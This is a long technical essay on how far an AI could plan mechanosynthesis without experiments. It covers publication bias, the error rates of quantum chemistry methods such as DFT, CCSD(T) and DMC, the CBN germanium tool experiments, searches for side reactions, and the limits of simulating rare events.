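Research with scanning probe microscopes has all three defects. In *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026) look back on two decades of work at the University of Nottingham. They recall a remark by John Pethica, a physicist who influenced the invention of the atomic force microscope, that all probe microscopists share a guilty secret: stacks of unexplained images at the bottom of filing cabinets. Nobody could interpret these images because the structure of the tip that made them was unknown.

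The Nottingham group also tried to transfer a hydrogen atom from a tip to a dangling bond on silicon, as the Alberta and IBM groups did in 2017, but never succeeded. The review mentions this in a parenthesis and doesn't give the number of attempts, the distances or details of the tips. Someone who read only the two 2017 papers would conclude that two laboratories tried and both succeeded, although at least three have tried.

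The review also describes a result that many people could reproduce but had misread. In 2013 a group published AFM images with sharp lines between neighbouring molecules and identified them as hydrogen bonds, weak links between a hydrogen atom in one molecule and an atom in the next. The Nottingham group saw similar lines exactly where hydrogen bonds were expected and published its own explanation in 2014, based on how the approaching tip shifts the electrons. Prokop Hapala, Pavel Jelínek and colleagues then showed that a simple model could produce the lines without any electrons between the molecules, because the flexible molecule at the end of the tip bends as it passes over. Researchers in Finland and the Netherlands confirmed this with molecules that hold two nitrogen atoms close together with no bond between them, where a line still appeared. Alonso Perez and colleagues conclude that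 the "most misleading images are often those that directly confirm our expectations." This warning also applies to the carbon yields from inverted-mode STM.

Most people who build structures with a probe push atoms sideways across a surface. Picking atoms up and putting them down is much less common because it tends to change the tip. When the Nottingham group tried to deposit single copper atoms, they rarely succeeded several times in a row, and clusters of atoms often came off instead. Other groups have deposited single atoms consistently over hundreds of attempts. Mechanosynthesis requires picking atoms up and putting them down, so designers have less experience to draw on for the technique they most need to learn about.

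### Can a capable model correct for the bias?

A very capable AI could correct for this bias as a careful chemist does, by reading the criticism of the A-Lab, giving less weight to patents, and assuming that most failures are missing from the literature.

A correction is sometimes possible. In the example of the 1,000 attempts, dividing the odds by 18 gives the right answer, provided that someone has measured that factor. A modest number of unselected experiments would be enough to measure it. If a laboratory made 100 attempts at the reaction and reported every one, it would know the true success rate to within about ten percentage points.

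A model could also catch errors that conflict with the rest of chemistry or with the raw data. Leeman and colleagues reached their conclusions about the A-Lab by reanalysing its published results. Hapala and Jelínek explained the false hydrogen bonds using only the positions of the atoms and simple formulas for the forces between them. An AI might have made either correction faster and without using an instrument. It could also search old failures easily, which is why *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues for writing them down.

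Direct tests so far have been less encouraging. Beker and colleagues tried a statistical correction meant for this problem. It treats unreported conditions as untested instead of unsuitable. The corrected model predicted the right group of solvents 42% of the time, compared with 46% for a similar model without the correction, a difference well within the margin of error.

Yu and colleagues asked two general-purpose language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, to judge whether 751 proposed reactions were feasible, and compared the answers with those of the two chemists. The models averaged 68% and 66% across four sources of reactions, where guessing would score 50%. Of the 14 zero-yield reactions that the chemists also considered infeasible, each model rejected only four. The sample is small and the chemists' judgements are not experiments, but both models erred towards calling reactions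 feasible, as would be expected when failures are missing from the literature. The researchers also trained a smaller model on artificial failures. Its average score rose, but it became slightly worse at judging reactions proposed by planning software, which is how such a model would be used in practice.

Even a better model could not determine a reaction's true success rate from the published results alone. The 450 successes and 25 failures in the example would look the same if chemists had made only 475 attempts and published them all, but the reaction would then work 95% of the time instead of half the time. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that more data of the same kind cannot restore what publication has filtered out. That is correct, but a model can also use other kinds of evidence, including the absence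 of published reports.

Suppose an AI thinks a reaction has a 50% chance of working and finds no report of it. If it knows that one competent laboratory tried the reaction, and that laboratories publish 90% of their successes, it should lower its estimate to about 9%. If there is only a 10% chance that anyone tried, it should lower its estimate only to 48%. A missing report is therefore useful evidence of failure for obvious reactions that many chemists would have tried. It was a poor guide to Jia's amines, because the rarely used ones worked about as well as the popular ones.

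Very few laboratories have attempted mechanosynthesis, so an AI can infer almost nothing from the absence of published results for a particular tool and surface. Laboratories in Nottingham and elsewhere may hold some unpublished results, usually without a record of the tip. For most combinations of tool, surface and temperature, no one has run an experiment, and an AI would have to calculate the outcome from physics.

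## How accurately quantum chemistry predicts energies and reaction rates

Physicists have known the equation behind chemical reactions since 1926. Three years later Paul Dirac wrote that the laws of chemistry were complete and that the only difficulty lay in "equations that are too complex to be solved", a remark that O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues (2021) quote in *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete*. An AI could therefore in principle calculate the outcome of a positional reaction that nobody has tried, but it would have to approximate, and the size of its errors would determine which outcomes it could predict.

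### Why exact solutions are unaffordable

Chemists usually hold the nuclei still and solve for the electrons. In atomic units, the energy of the electrons comes from the operator

H = −½ Σᵢ ∇ᵢ² − Σᵢ Σ_A Z_A / |rᵢ − R_A| + Σ_{i<j} 1 / |rᵢ − rⱼ|.

The three terms are the kinetic energy of the electrons, their attraction to nuclei with charges Z_A at positions R_A, and their repulsion from one another. Adding the repulsion between the nuclei to the lowest energy that solves the equation gives one point on the potential energy surface. Holding the nuclei still is usually a good approximation because nuclei are thousands of times heavier than electrons.

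Because electrons repel each other, a chemist cannot solve for each one separately. The solution, called the wavefunction, depends on the positions of all the electrons at once. Adamantane has 76 electrons with three coordinates each, so a table of its wavefunction with only ten points along each of the 228 coordinates would have 10²²⁸ entries.

Chemists reduce the number of possible electron arrangements by allowing electrons to occupy only a limited set of patterns, called orbitals. The smallest sensible set for adamantane's 56 outer electrons has 56 orbitals, each with room for two electrons. There are still about 6 × 10³¹ ways to fill them, and an exact calculation has to weight each one correctly. Approximations work because nearly all of these arrangements contribute almost nothing in an ordinary molecule.

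### Three approximations

Many methods start from Hartree–Fock theory, which treats each electron as moving in the average field of the others. This typically recovers about 99% of a molecule's total energy, but the total is so large that the missing 1% is comparable to the energy of the chemical bonds. The missing energy comes mostly from correlation, the way electrons avoid one another from moment to moment.

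Density functional theory (DFT) replaces the wavefunction with the electron density, which depends on only three coordinates regardless of the number of electrons. DFT would be exact with the correct formula for one part of the energy, the exchange–correlation functional. That formula is unknown, so researchers have proposed hundreds of approximations. The simpler ones use only the density and related quantities near each point. Hybrid functionals also include part of the Hartree–Fock energy, which makes them slower but usually more accurate.

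CCSD(T), which chemists often call the gold standard, starts from the Hartree–Fock arrangement and includes the effect of electrons jumping into empty orbitals, singly and in pairs. It then adds an estimate of the effect of three electrons jumping together. More complete methods, such as CCSDT(Q), treat triple jumps fully and estimate the effect of quadruple ones.

Diffusion Monte Carlo (DMC) randomly moves a population of sample points through the space of all the electron coordinates, copying points in favourable places and deleting others, until their distribution matches the shape of the lowest-energy wavefunction. But a wavefunction for electrons is positive in some regions and negative in others, and the number of points in a region can't be negative. Researchers therefore take the boundaries between these regions, called nodes, from a faster calculation and keep them fixed. Apart from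 statistical noise, the resulting energy is exact if the nodes are right and too high otherwise.

The costs grow at very different rates with the size of the system, N:

| Method | Growth in cost | Effect of doubling N |
|---|---|---|
| DFT, simpler functionals | N³ | 8 times |
| DFT, hybrid functionals | N⁴ | 16 times |
| DMC with fixed nodes | about N³ to N⁴ | 8 to 16 times |
| CCSD(T) | N⁷ | 128 times |
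| CCSDT(Q) | N⁹ | 512 times |
| Exact solution in a set of orbitals | exponential | roughly squares the cost |

The 206-atom bearing from *Nanosystems* has about eight times as many atoms as adamantane. A DFT calculation with a simple functional would take about 500 times as much computing for the bearing as for adamantane, and a CCSD(T) calculation about two million times as much. DMC scales well but needs a lot of computing even for small molecules. Lambie, López Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *Nodal error behind discrepancies between coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo*, used 420,000 processor-core hours to compute a standard DMC value for the attraction between two acetic acid molecules, 16 atoms in all.

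Local versions of CCSD(T) limit the steep growth in computing time by simplifying the correlation between distant electrons. They can handle hundreds of atoms, although Lambie and colleagues warn that their errors tend to grow with the size of the system. Since a positional reaction changes only a few bonds, a designer can also treat the few dozen atoms around it accurately and the rest with a faster, less accurate method.

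### What hardness proofs imply for ordinary molecules

O'Gorman and colleagues showed that finding the lowest energy of a given number of electrons in a given set of orbitals is QMA-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any other problem in the class QMA. QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most theorists therefore expect that no fast method, even on a quantum computer, solves every case correctly.

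The proof concerns the worst case, and the cases it uses, unlike molecules, have no nuclei. The difficulty comes entirely from an artificial choice of orbitals, into which the proof encodes another hard problem. O'Gorman and colleagues leave open whether the problem stays hard when the electrons surround real nuclei and the orbitals suit them. They also say the result is not "a categorical roadblock".

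Finding the best Hartree–Fock solution is NP-hard in the worst case, as *Learning, Optimizing, and Simulating Fermions with Quantum Computers* (2023) explains, but chemists' programs routinely find good solutions for ordinary molecules. Adamantane and diamond are easy cases, with electrons in well-separated pairs and a large gap between filled and empty orbitals. Under the usual assumptions, the hardness proofs rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to work for every input, but designers need reliable answers only for the structures they choose.

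The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about computational hardness, was refuted in October 2026. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each, must grow as 2 to the power of some constant times *n*, the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation that a Claude model found. Arguments that exact quantum chemistry must take exponential time can therefore no longer rely on this hypothesis.

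OpenAI's claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) has not made chemistry any easier. The proof by O'Gorman and colleagues did not use the hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new even for some other NP problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

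### From energy errors to rate errors

An energy error matters to a designer mainly through its effect on rates. Since a reaction's rate is proportional to exp(−E_b / k_B T), an error of ΔE in the barrier changes the predicted rate by a factor of

exp(ΔE / k_B T).

| Error in barrier | Rate error at 298 K | Rate error at 77 K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kcal/mol | 1.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 kcal/mol | 5 times | 700 times |
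| 2 kcal/mol | 29 times | 500,000 times |
| 5 kcal/mol | 4,600 times | 10¹⁴ times |

Chemical accuracy, an error of 1 kcal/mol, is a fairly loose standard for rates. At 4 kelvin, that error changes the predicted rate by a factor of about 10⁵⁵, which has no practical meaning. At that temperature, the designer mostly needs to know whether a barrier exists and whether a light atom could tunnel through it.

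The comparison between an intended reaction and its closest rival is often more important than either rate. For the intended reaction to win 99.9% of the time, its barrier has to be lower by

k_B T × ln 999,

assuming the two reactions are otherwise alike. This is 4.1 kcal/mol at room temperature but only 1.1 at 77 kelvin. If the calculated difference could be wrong by 2 kcal/mol, a cautious designer would look for a lead of at least 6.1 kcal/mol at room temperature or 3.1 at 77 kelvin. So although cold makes predicted rates much less accurate, it makes a safe choice of reaction easier to find.

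### Pushing until the barrier vanishes

In mechanosynthesis the tool can push until no barrier remains. The reaction then happens almost at once, and an energy error changes the depth at which this occurs instead of the rate. The shift in depth is roughly

δz ≈ ΔE / |dE_b/dz|,

where dE_b/dz is the change in the barrier for each unit of distance that the tool moves.

CBN calculated a barrier of 1.2 electronvolts for removing hydrogen from silicon. If the barrier falls evenly to zero over the last 0.1 nanometres, an error of 1 kcal/mol shifts the point at which the reaction happens by 0.004 nanometres, and an error of 5 kcal/mol shifts it by 0.018 nanometres. The larger error would make a room-temperature rate wrong by a factor of 4,600, but with the researchers' steps of 0.05 nanometres it would add at most one approach.

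Cowie and colleagues describe their placement of carbon pairs in the same way. In their simulation, the energy falls overall, and the work done by moving the two surfaces overcomes every barrier. This is probably the best reason to think that ordinary DFT is accurate enough for many positional reactions.

The advantage has limits. A tool that goes too deep may also cause unwanted reactions. CBN's researchers could also stop after each approach and check the result, which an AI without a laboratory could not do. Pushing does not help when the tool withdraws, because the outcome then depends on which bond breaks first.

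### Errors on standard benchmarks

Chemists test DFT functionals on GMTKN55, a collection of 55 sets of reaction energies, barriers and weak attractions among molecules made mostly of lighter elements. The reference values come largely from CCSD(T) and similar calculations. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives results for eight functionals, including Skala, which it introduces. The table shows the average errors for five of them in kcal/mol. The last column converts the barrier error into a rate error at room temperature.

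| Functional | Type | Reaction energies | Barriers | Rate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| revPBE | simpler | 3.33 | 7.84 | 560,000 times |
| B3LYP | hybrid | 2.60 | 5.10 | 5,500 times |
| M06-2X | hybrid | 1.19 | 1.22 | 8 times |
| ωB97M-V | hybrid | 1.06 | 1.33 | 9 times |
| Skala | learned | 0.48 | 1.75 | 19 times |

The reaction energies are for 51 varied organic and inorganic reactions, and the barriers are from the largest of the barrier sets, which has 76 entries. The better functionals come close to chemical accuracy on these tests, but B3LYP, for many years the most popular functional in chemistry, does not.

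A functional that is accurate for one kind of problem may be inaccurate for another. M06-2X has the lowest error of the eight functionals on the main barrier set but the highest, 8.2 kcal/mol, for breaking up compounds of heavier elements. A designer would want to test a functional on molecules as similar as possible to the tool and workpiece, which is easier when someone has already measured or accurately calculated the energies of such molecules.

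Skala, built by Microsoft Research, is a neural network with about 385,000 parameters. It takes the same inputs as the simpler functionals but learned from data how the density in one place affects the energy in another. Its computing time grows at the same N³ rate as theirs. Its weighted average error across all 55 sets is 2.8 kcal/mol, compared with 3.2 for ωB97M-V and 8.4 for revPBE. It had the lowest error on 32 sets. The weighting emphasizes sets with small energies, so these averages are not typical errors for a reaction.

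Luise and colleagues trained their model on about 400,000 energy differences, nearly all from calculations at or near the level of CCSD(T). An earlier version, trained on about 150,000, was less accurate, and their tests show that more varied training data reduce the error. In this part of chemistry, researchers can make up for missing measurements by buying more computing time. An AI could presumably do the same without a laboratory, as long as the reference method is accurate.

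One of the 55 sets shows how much relevant training data can help. It contains 43 decomposition energies of artificial molecules, generated almost at random to test methods on bonding that no chemist would expect. Skala has an average error of 2.6 kcal/mol on this set, compared with 15 to 36 kcal/mol for the seven other functionals. Skala's training data included decomposition energies of similar random structures, so the set does not test it on entirely unfamiliar chemistry.

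Another set, closer to machine parts, compares the energies of different cages of 60 carbon atoms, many of them highly strained. B3LYP has the lowest average error on this set, at 2.4 kcal/mol, compared with 8.2 for Skala and 11.9 for ωB97M-V. A functional with a good overall score can therefore still do badly on strained carbon. The electrons in these cages spread over many atoms, unlike those in diamond's single bonds, so the result may apply more to bare diamond surfaces and nanotubes than to the inside of a gear.

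Skala was trained only on atoms and molecules, so solids provide a further test. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange–correlation functional in CP2K* (Pototschnig, Pöschel and colleagues, 2026) applied it to crystals without retraining. For thirteen forms of ice, the average error in the energy that holds the crystal together was about 0.3 kcal/mol compared with DMC. But on a benchmark of equilibrium lattice constants, the distances over which a crystal's structure repeats, Skala's values were consistently too short. In a bearing, such an error would change the calculated gap between the shaft and the sleeve. Older functionals may be safer for such distances, and results for diamond can be checked against X-ray measurements.

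### Radicals, stretched bonds and competing arrangements

A tool tip often carries an unpaired electron, and it works by stretching bonds until they break. Radicals at rest are usually no harder to calculate than ordinary molecules. GMTKN55 includes a set of 43 energies that measure how stable various radicals are, and the average errors on this set are 0.4 kcal/mol for Skala and 0.8 kcal/mol for ωB97M-V.

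Stretched bonds are harder to model, even in H₂, the simplest molecule. At the normal bond length, one arrangement of the electrons dominates, with both in an orbital shared between the atoms. When the atoms are far apart, each should keep one electron, but the shared orbital still puts both on the same atom half of the time, which requires much more energy. The correct description is an equal mixture of two arrangements, so a method that starts from only one of them starts with a poor approximation.

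The "(T)" in CCSD(T) can then fail badly. It adds up terms of the form

−|V|² / Δ,

where V measures how strongly two arrangements mix and Δ is the energy needed to get from one to the other. When one arrangement dominates, Δ is large and the terms are small. As a bond stretches, Δ shrinks towards zero and the estimate can grow without limit. Chemists describe such systems as multi-reference, because a good calculation has to start from several arrangements.

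DFT has a different weakness because in most functionals an electron repels itself. The error is worst when one electron is shared between two distant places, as when two hydrogen nuclei with a single electron between them move apart. On the benchmark set for this problem, Skala's average error is 12.7 kcal/mol, compared with 8.7 for M06-2X, the best of the eight functionals, and 23.4 for revPBE. The bond in a withdrawing tool is a milder case because it normally breaks into two neutral halves with one electron each.

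Skala is also less accurate when no single arrangement of electrons dominates. On a standard set of 200 energies for breaking small molecules into atoms, its average error was 0.92 kcal/mol for the 183 cases with one dominant arrangement and 1.23 for all 200, which implies an average of about 4.6 for the other 17. Luise and colleagues say they had no training data for such cases because their reference methods are reliable only when one arrangement dominates.

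These problems can arise on the surfaces that matter for mechanosynthesis. On bare silicon (100), each surface atom has a dangling bond that pairs only weakly with its neighbour's. Theorists disagreed for years over whether the pairs of atoms lie flat or tilt, because the energies are close and the answer depended on how a method treated the two dangling-bond electrons. Capping the surface with hydrogen puts these electrons into strong bonds and removes most of the difficulty, so calculations tend to be easiest for the surfaces that are easiest to build on.

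Specialised methods can treat a few hard-to-model electrons exactly and the rest approximately. The computation required grows exponentially only with the number of electrons treated exactly. With half the electrons in each spin, two electrons in two orbitals have 4 possible arrangements, and fourteen electrons in fourteen orbitals have about 12 million, which a computer can manage. These methods can therefore easily handle one breaking bond.

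Accurate calculations are also becoming possible for molecules much harder to model than a tool made of carbon, hydrogen and germanium. Nitrogen-fixing bacteria use a cluster containing seven iron atoms and one molybdenum atom, which was long the standard example of a molecule that would need a quantum computer to simulate. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026) reports that ordinary computers reached chemical accuracy for a model of this cluster.

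### When the best methods disagree

Most of these benchmarks use CCSD(T) results as the correct values. In 2021 Yasmine Al-Hamdani and colleagues found that CCSD(T) and DMC, the two most trusted methods for large systems, disagreed about how strongly some large molecules attract each other. The gap reached 25% for a C₆₀ cage held inside another molecule. Experiments can't easily show which method is right, because a measured attraction includes the effects of heat and solvent, while the calculations are for two rigid molecules in a vacuum at absolute zero.

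The disagreement later appeared in small molecules too, where it was easier to investigate. For two acetic acid molecules joined by hydrogen bonds, DMC gave an attraction of 20.2 kcal/mol and CCSD(T) gave 19.4. Lambie and colleagues removed the approximations one at a time. In the CCSD(T) calculation, they used larger sets of orbitals, included the inner electrons and added more kinds of electron jump, but the result barely changed. They then improved the nodes in DMC, which lowered its value to 19.65 ± 0.14, in agreement with their best comparable coupled-cluster value of 19.52. Improving the nodes also resolved the disagreement for a water molecule attached to a small piece of protein. For these two pairs, CCSD(T) was right and the fixed nodes had caused the error in DMC. The improved calculation for acetic acid took 2.9 million core hours, not counting the work of finding the nodes.

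Nakano, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the impact of nodal surface optimization in fixed-node diffusion Monte Carlo*, used a less computationally demanding method to improve the nodes for twelve pairs of molecules. For the hydrogen-bonded pairs, the average gap between DMC and CCSD(T) fell from 0.43 to 0.18 kcal/mol. For pairs held together mainly by dispersion, the weak attraction between the fluctuating electrons of any two molecules, better nodes made almost no difference, so the gap for those pairs must have another cause.

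The "(T)" is again one possible cause of the gap between CCSD(T) and DMC. In 2025 Tobias Schäfer and colleagues reported that a modified version, which does not grow too large in big molecules with easily shifted electrons, made coupled-cluster results agree with DMC for nine stacked complexes. But the modification approximates a method that is itself not always accurate. *Intermolecular Interactions of Large Systems* (2026) instead estimates the CCSDT(Q) result and finds that CCSD(T) is off by at most 4.5% in the worst case, where DMC had suggested 25%. On this evidence, CCSD(T) overestimates the attraction between flat stacked molecules, but by much less than its full difference from DMC.

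Crystals show a similar pattern. In *Predicting molecular crystal stability to experimental accuracy* (2026), the two methods differ by more than 10 kJ/mol (2.4 kcal/mol) for naphthalene and anthracene. A correction based on the modified method changes the results by 3.7 and 5.1 kJ/mol, so much of the gap remains. In November, *Brueckner Orbitals in Local Pair Natural Orbital Coupled-Cluster Theory* (2026) still called the dispute an "ongoing controversy".

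The dispute probably has a modest effect on machine parts. The two methods disagree most about flat molecules with mobile electrons, whereas diamond-like parts have single bonds and hydrogen-covered faces. Among Nakano's twelve pairs, those most like these parts involve pentane or cyclopentane, and the methods differ on them by 0.2 to 0.35 kcal/mol, or about 5% to 9%. This could matter for the total attraction between a shaft and its sleeve. It should matter less for how freely the shaft turns, which depends on how the attraction changes with angle, because much of the error would be the same at every angle. Covalent bonds are far stronger, at around 100 kcal/mol, so the dispute has little bearing on whether a tool can form one.

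### Which bond breaks, germanium or silicon?

As CBN's tool withdraws, it leaves its carbon pair on the surface only if the germanium–carbon bond breaks before the silicon–carbon bond. Cowie and colleagues estimated both bond strengths with a hybrid functional, using small molecules as proxies for the tool and the surface. They obtained 5.200 electronvolts for germanium–carbon and 5.139 for silicon–carbon.

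In the experiment, the germanium–carbon bond broke in the great majority of trials, but in this calculation the silicon–carbon bond is weaker by 0.061 electronvolts, or 1.4 kcal/mol. If the weaker bond broke more often by a factor of exp(ΔE / k_B T), the silicon–carbon bond would break about eleven times as often as the germanium–carbon bond at room temperature, and the tool would deliver its carbon only about one time in twelve. At the experiment's temperature of 4 kelvin, it would practically never deliver its carbon.

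The simplest explanation is that the gap is too small for the method to resolve. Errors of one or two kcal/mol are normal for hybrid functionals, although they partly cancel when the two bonds are similar. The chance that germanium–carbon is the weaker bond is about 24% if the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 2 kcal/mol, and about 8% if it is 1 kcal/mol. A sensible forecast from these two numbers would have leaned slightly towards failure, with little confidence. CCSD(T) could have reduced the uncertainty, but only for the proxy molecules.

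Bond energy may also be the wrong quantity to compare. A bond under tension breaks when the pull exceeds the greatest force it can bear. In a common simple model of a bond, the Morse potential, this force is

F_max = √(kD / 8),

where D is the bond's energy and k is its stiffness. The two values of D differ by 1.2%, so a germanium–carbon bond only 2% less stiff than the silicon–carbon bond would fail first, even if the calculated energies were perfect. Bonds to germanium are usually somewhat softer than the corresponding bonds to silicon, which may be part of the reason the tool works.

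The surroundings also matter. The same tool was much less reliable on bare silicon, and the two proxy energies could not have predicted this because they would be identical for both surfaces.

The proxy calculation could have shown before the experiment that the two bonds were nearly equal and that this step needed a better calculation or a different tool. Other calculations for the same reaction had much larger margins. For example, the four-carbon chain and its alternatives differed by more than 2 electronvolts (46 kcal/mol), which is larger than any plausible error in a good functional.

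A simulation of the whole withdrawal by Cowie and colleagues was better suited to the question. It used DFT for the atoms near the reaction and a less computationally demanding method for the rest, and the germanium–carbon bond broke as it did in the laboratory. However, they published the simulation together with the experimental results, so it was not a blind prediction, and it modeled only one of the several ways the tool's legs could have attached to the silicon.

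## What an energy calculation does not tell a designer

A designer with a program that gave the exact energy of any arrangement of atoms would still have to choose which arrangements to try. The 206-atom bearing has 612 coordinates, and testing just two values of each would take about 10¹⁸⁴ calculations. The program would also describe only the structure in the computer, which may differ from the one in the vacuum chamber. It would not show directly whether a device would last a day or how to make it.

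### Searching for side reactions

A chemist can find the barrier to a known reaction by calculating a path between the starting molecule and the product. Finding the barriers to side reactions is harder because their products are unknown. Search programs start in one valley of the potential energy surface and look for passes out of it. At a true pass, the energy falls along one line and rises in every other direction. The program then goes downhill on the far side to find the product, which is another valley with its own passes.

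Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RxnScope*, trained a model to speed up this search. The user supplies a molecule and a group of one to six atoms that might react, and the model proposes a product together with the pass that leads to it. Conventional calculations then check the proposal. The number of possible groups grows quickly with the size of the structure:

| Structure | Atoms | Groups of one to six atoms |
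|---|---|---|
| Li's test molecule | 12 | 2,509 |
| Adamantane | 26 | 314,000 |
| CBN's germanium tool | 49 | 16 million |
| Bearing from *Nanosystems* | 206 | 100 billion |

Most groups of atoms in the bearing contain atoms too far apart to react together. If each atom can react only with its 11 nearest neighbours, at most about 520,000 groups remain, and that number grows in proportion to the size of the part.

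The test molecule, 3-hydroperoxypropanal, is a small compound of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. The new program found 64 reactions from it, an established search method found 73, and a program that lists possible products by rule found 30. Li and colleagues then restarted their search from five of the products and found 473 more reactions.

The three programs found 17, 18 and 8 of the 18 reactions with barriers below 70 kcal/mol. The close agreement between the first two suggests that they missed few reactions, although the total of 18 would not include a reaction that all three missed. Heat alone could never drive a reaction over a 70 kcal/mol barrier at room temperature, so this cutoff leaves a wide margin for ordinary chemistry. The margin is narrower for mechanosynthesis, where pressing on the atoms can remove a barrier.

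Overlooking a reaction can matter far more than miscalculating the energy of one. In a published network of reactions between hydrogen cyanide and water, Li and colleagues found an alternative to one listed reaction. The alternative leads to a different product through a transition state 34.6 kcal/mol lower in energy. If the two reactions are otherwise alike, the alternative would be about 10²⁵ times faster at room temperature, so even a perfect calculation of the listed reaction would have predicted the wrong product.

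Larger searches are now possible. *ReactionAtlas* (Gugler, Eissler and colleagues, 2026) started with eight simple substances, including water and formaldehyde, and reached about 12,000 compounds linked by 47,000 reactions. The program uses energy barriers to estimate how much of each compound would form, and focuses mostly on the common ones. To check its coverage, the researchers compared the results with a list of relevant compounds that have Wikipedia articles. The search had found 83% of those with four carbon atoms but only 16% of those with five, because they had limited the computing time.

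Chemists have long debated whether certain sugars convert into each other by direct hydrogen transfer. The search found no such route, though it found 223 hydrogen transfers elsewhere, so Gugler and colleagues argue that it did not simply miss one. This is reasonable evidence, but they acknowledge that hydrogen could still tunnel through the barrier.

A similar search for one step of mechanosynthesis looks feasible. The 20 atoms nearest a reaction site form about 60,000 groups. At the speed Li and colleagues report, the model could generate possible outcomes for all of them on a single graphics processor in three and a half days, or for a hundred different tool positions in about a year. Checking those outcomes would take longer. The model would also need new training data, since it was trained only on carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, and CBN's experiments involve germanium and silicon.

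CBN's results suggest that such a search might catch only some failures. Cowie and colleagues predicted only one unwanted reaction at the tool's first contact with the surface, the removal of a neighbouring hydrogen atom. That reaction accounted for nine of the 24 failures.

### The real surface and the real tip

Calculations usually start from an ideal surface. At low temperature, each pair of surface atoms on bare silicon (100) tilts so that one atom sits higher than the other. The Nottingham group used an AFM tip at about 5 kelvin, with no voltage applied, to pull on a pair until it tilted the other way. Alonso Perez and colleagues report that in hundreds of attempts they could never flip a pair in its native arrangement without affecting a neighbour.

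A calculation with only one movable pair would therefore predict an event that never happened. Including the neighbours would fix this, but the researchers also found that nearby defects changed how readily a pair flipped. To predict the result at a particular site, a designer would need a map of the defects around it.

Some defects are easy to overlook. *Atomic defects of the hydrogen-terminated Silicon(100)-2x1 surface* describes one in which an extra oxygen atom sits inside a silicon pair. The defect only subtly affects neighbouring pairs in STM images, and an AFM was needed to show the oxygen atom. The microscope can also disturb the structure. In *Structural Control of Atomic Silicon Wires* (2025), bare silicon pairs flipped back and forth under the scanning current, and the flipping slowed as the researchers reduced the current.

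The position of the tip also matters. When the Nottingham group tried to add a copper atom to one already on a copper surface, a tip placed directly above the first atom only pushed that atom sideways. With the tip off to one side, the new atom transferred and the two formed a pair. Adding a third atom the same way produced a compact triangle, whereas pushing a third atom across the surface to join a pair had always produced a straight line. A calculation of the final energies could show which shape is more stable, but not which one a given movement of the tip would produce.

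With exact energies, a designer could simulate many tip positions and might well discover the off-centre method. But the simulation would need the correct tip structure, because the shape of the last few atoms can make some reactions impossible. CBN's inverted microscope reduces this problem because chemists know the structure of the tool molecule, although they don't always know how its three legs have attached to the silicon.

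The surface can also change between steps. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from two neighbouring rows, the atoms left behind sometimes rearranged into a new pair across the trough. A single missing atom left a site that kept switching between several shapes, even at 4 kelvin, so the next tool could encounter any of them.

### A femtosecond and a day

A simulation of moving atoms calculates the forces on them, moves each atom slightly and repeats. Each step can cover only about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), because a hydrogen atom bonded to carbon vibrates about once every 11 femtoseconds. Simulating one day of motion would therefore take 8.6 × 10¹⁹ steps. If each step took a millisecond to compute, which is extremely fast for quantum chemistry, the simulation would take 2.7 billion years. Faster approximate models reduce the computing time per step but do not greatly reduce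 the number of steps.

A designer can learn little about rare failures from a short simulation. Ware's simulated bearing turned once every 200 picoseconds, so a one-microsecond simulation would cover 5,000 turns, compared with 430 trillion in a day. If nothing broke, the designer could conclude from the rough rule for reaction rates that the lowest barrier to failure was probably above 0.39 electronvolts at room temperature. To have a 99% chance of lasting a day, a bearing needs a barrier of about 1.18 electronvolts if it has one weak point, or 1.36 if it has a thousand equally weak points.

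Several methods skip the long waits between rare events:

- **Kinetic Monte Carlo** starts with a list of the ways out of the current valley and the rate of each. The program picks one at random, favouring the faster ones, and moves the clock forward by a suitable waiting time. The results are reliable only if the list is complete.
- **Hyperdynamics**, which the physicist Arthur Voter introduced in 1997, raises the floor of the valley so that the atoms escape sooner. Raising it by 0.5 electronvolts at room temperature speeds up escapes by a factor of nearly 300 million, so a microsecond of simulation covers almost five minutes. The added energy must fall to zero at every pass, including passes that nobody has found.
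- **Temperature-accelerated dynamics** heats the atoms. A reaction with a barrier of 1 electronvolt takes about two hours at room temperature but 11 nanoseconds at 1,000 kelvin. Heat also favours different reactions, so the program has to work out which would have come first in the cold, using assumptions about how rates change with temperature.
- **Parallel replica dynamics** runs many copies at once and waits for any of them to escape. It needs the fewest assumptions but saves the least time. A million processors would still take 2,700 years to simulate the day.

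All four methods assume that atoms usually stay in a valley long enough that their next move does not depend on how they got there. The standard versions also treat atomic nuclei as classical particles, which cannot tunnel, and this is a serious omission for hydrogen at 4 kelvin. Cowie and colleagues list tunnelling among the possible causes of their nine unwanted hydrogen removals.

The barriers to damaging reactions also change as a machine's parts turn. Suppose that during 1% of each turn, the barrier to one such reaction is 0.2 electronvolts lower than usual. At room temperature, that 1% would cause about 24 times as much damage as the rest of the turn. A designer who checked only a few angles could easily miss the lower barrier.

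### Making the first tools and parts

The energy of a finished bearing doesn't show whether any sequence of steps could build it. Each partly built structure has to stay intact until the next step and leave room for the tool. Even 20 pieces could go together in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. A planning program could reject most of these immediately, but it would have to search for side reactions at every step of the remaining orders.

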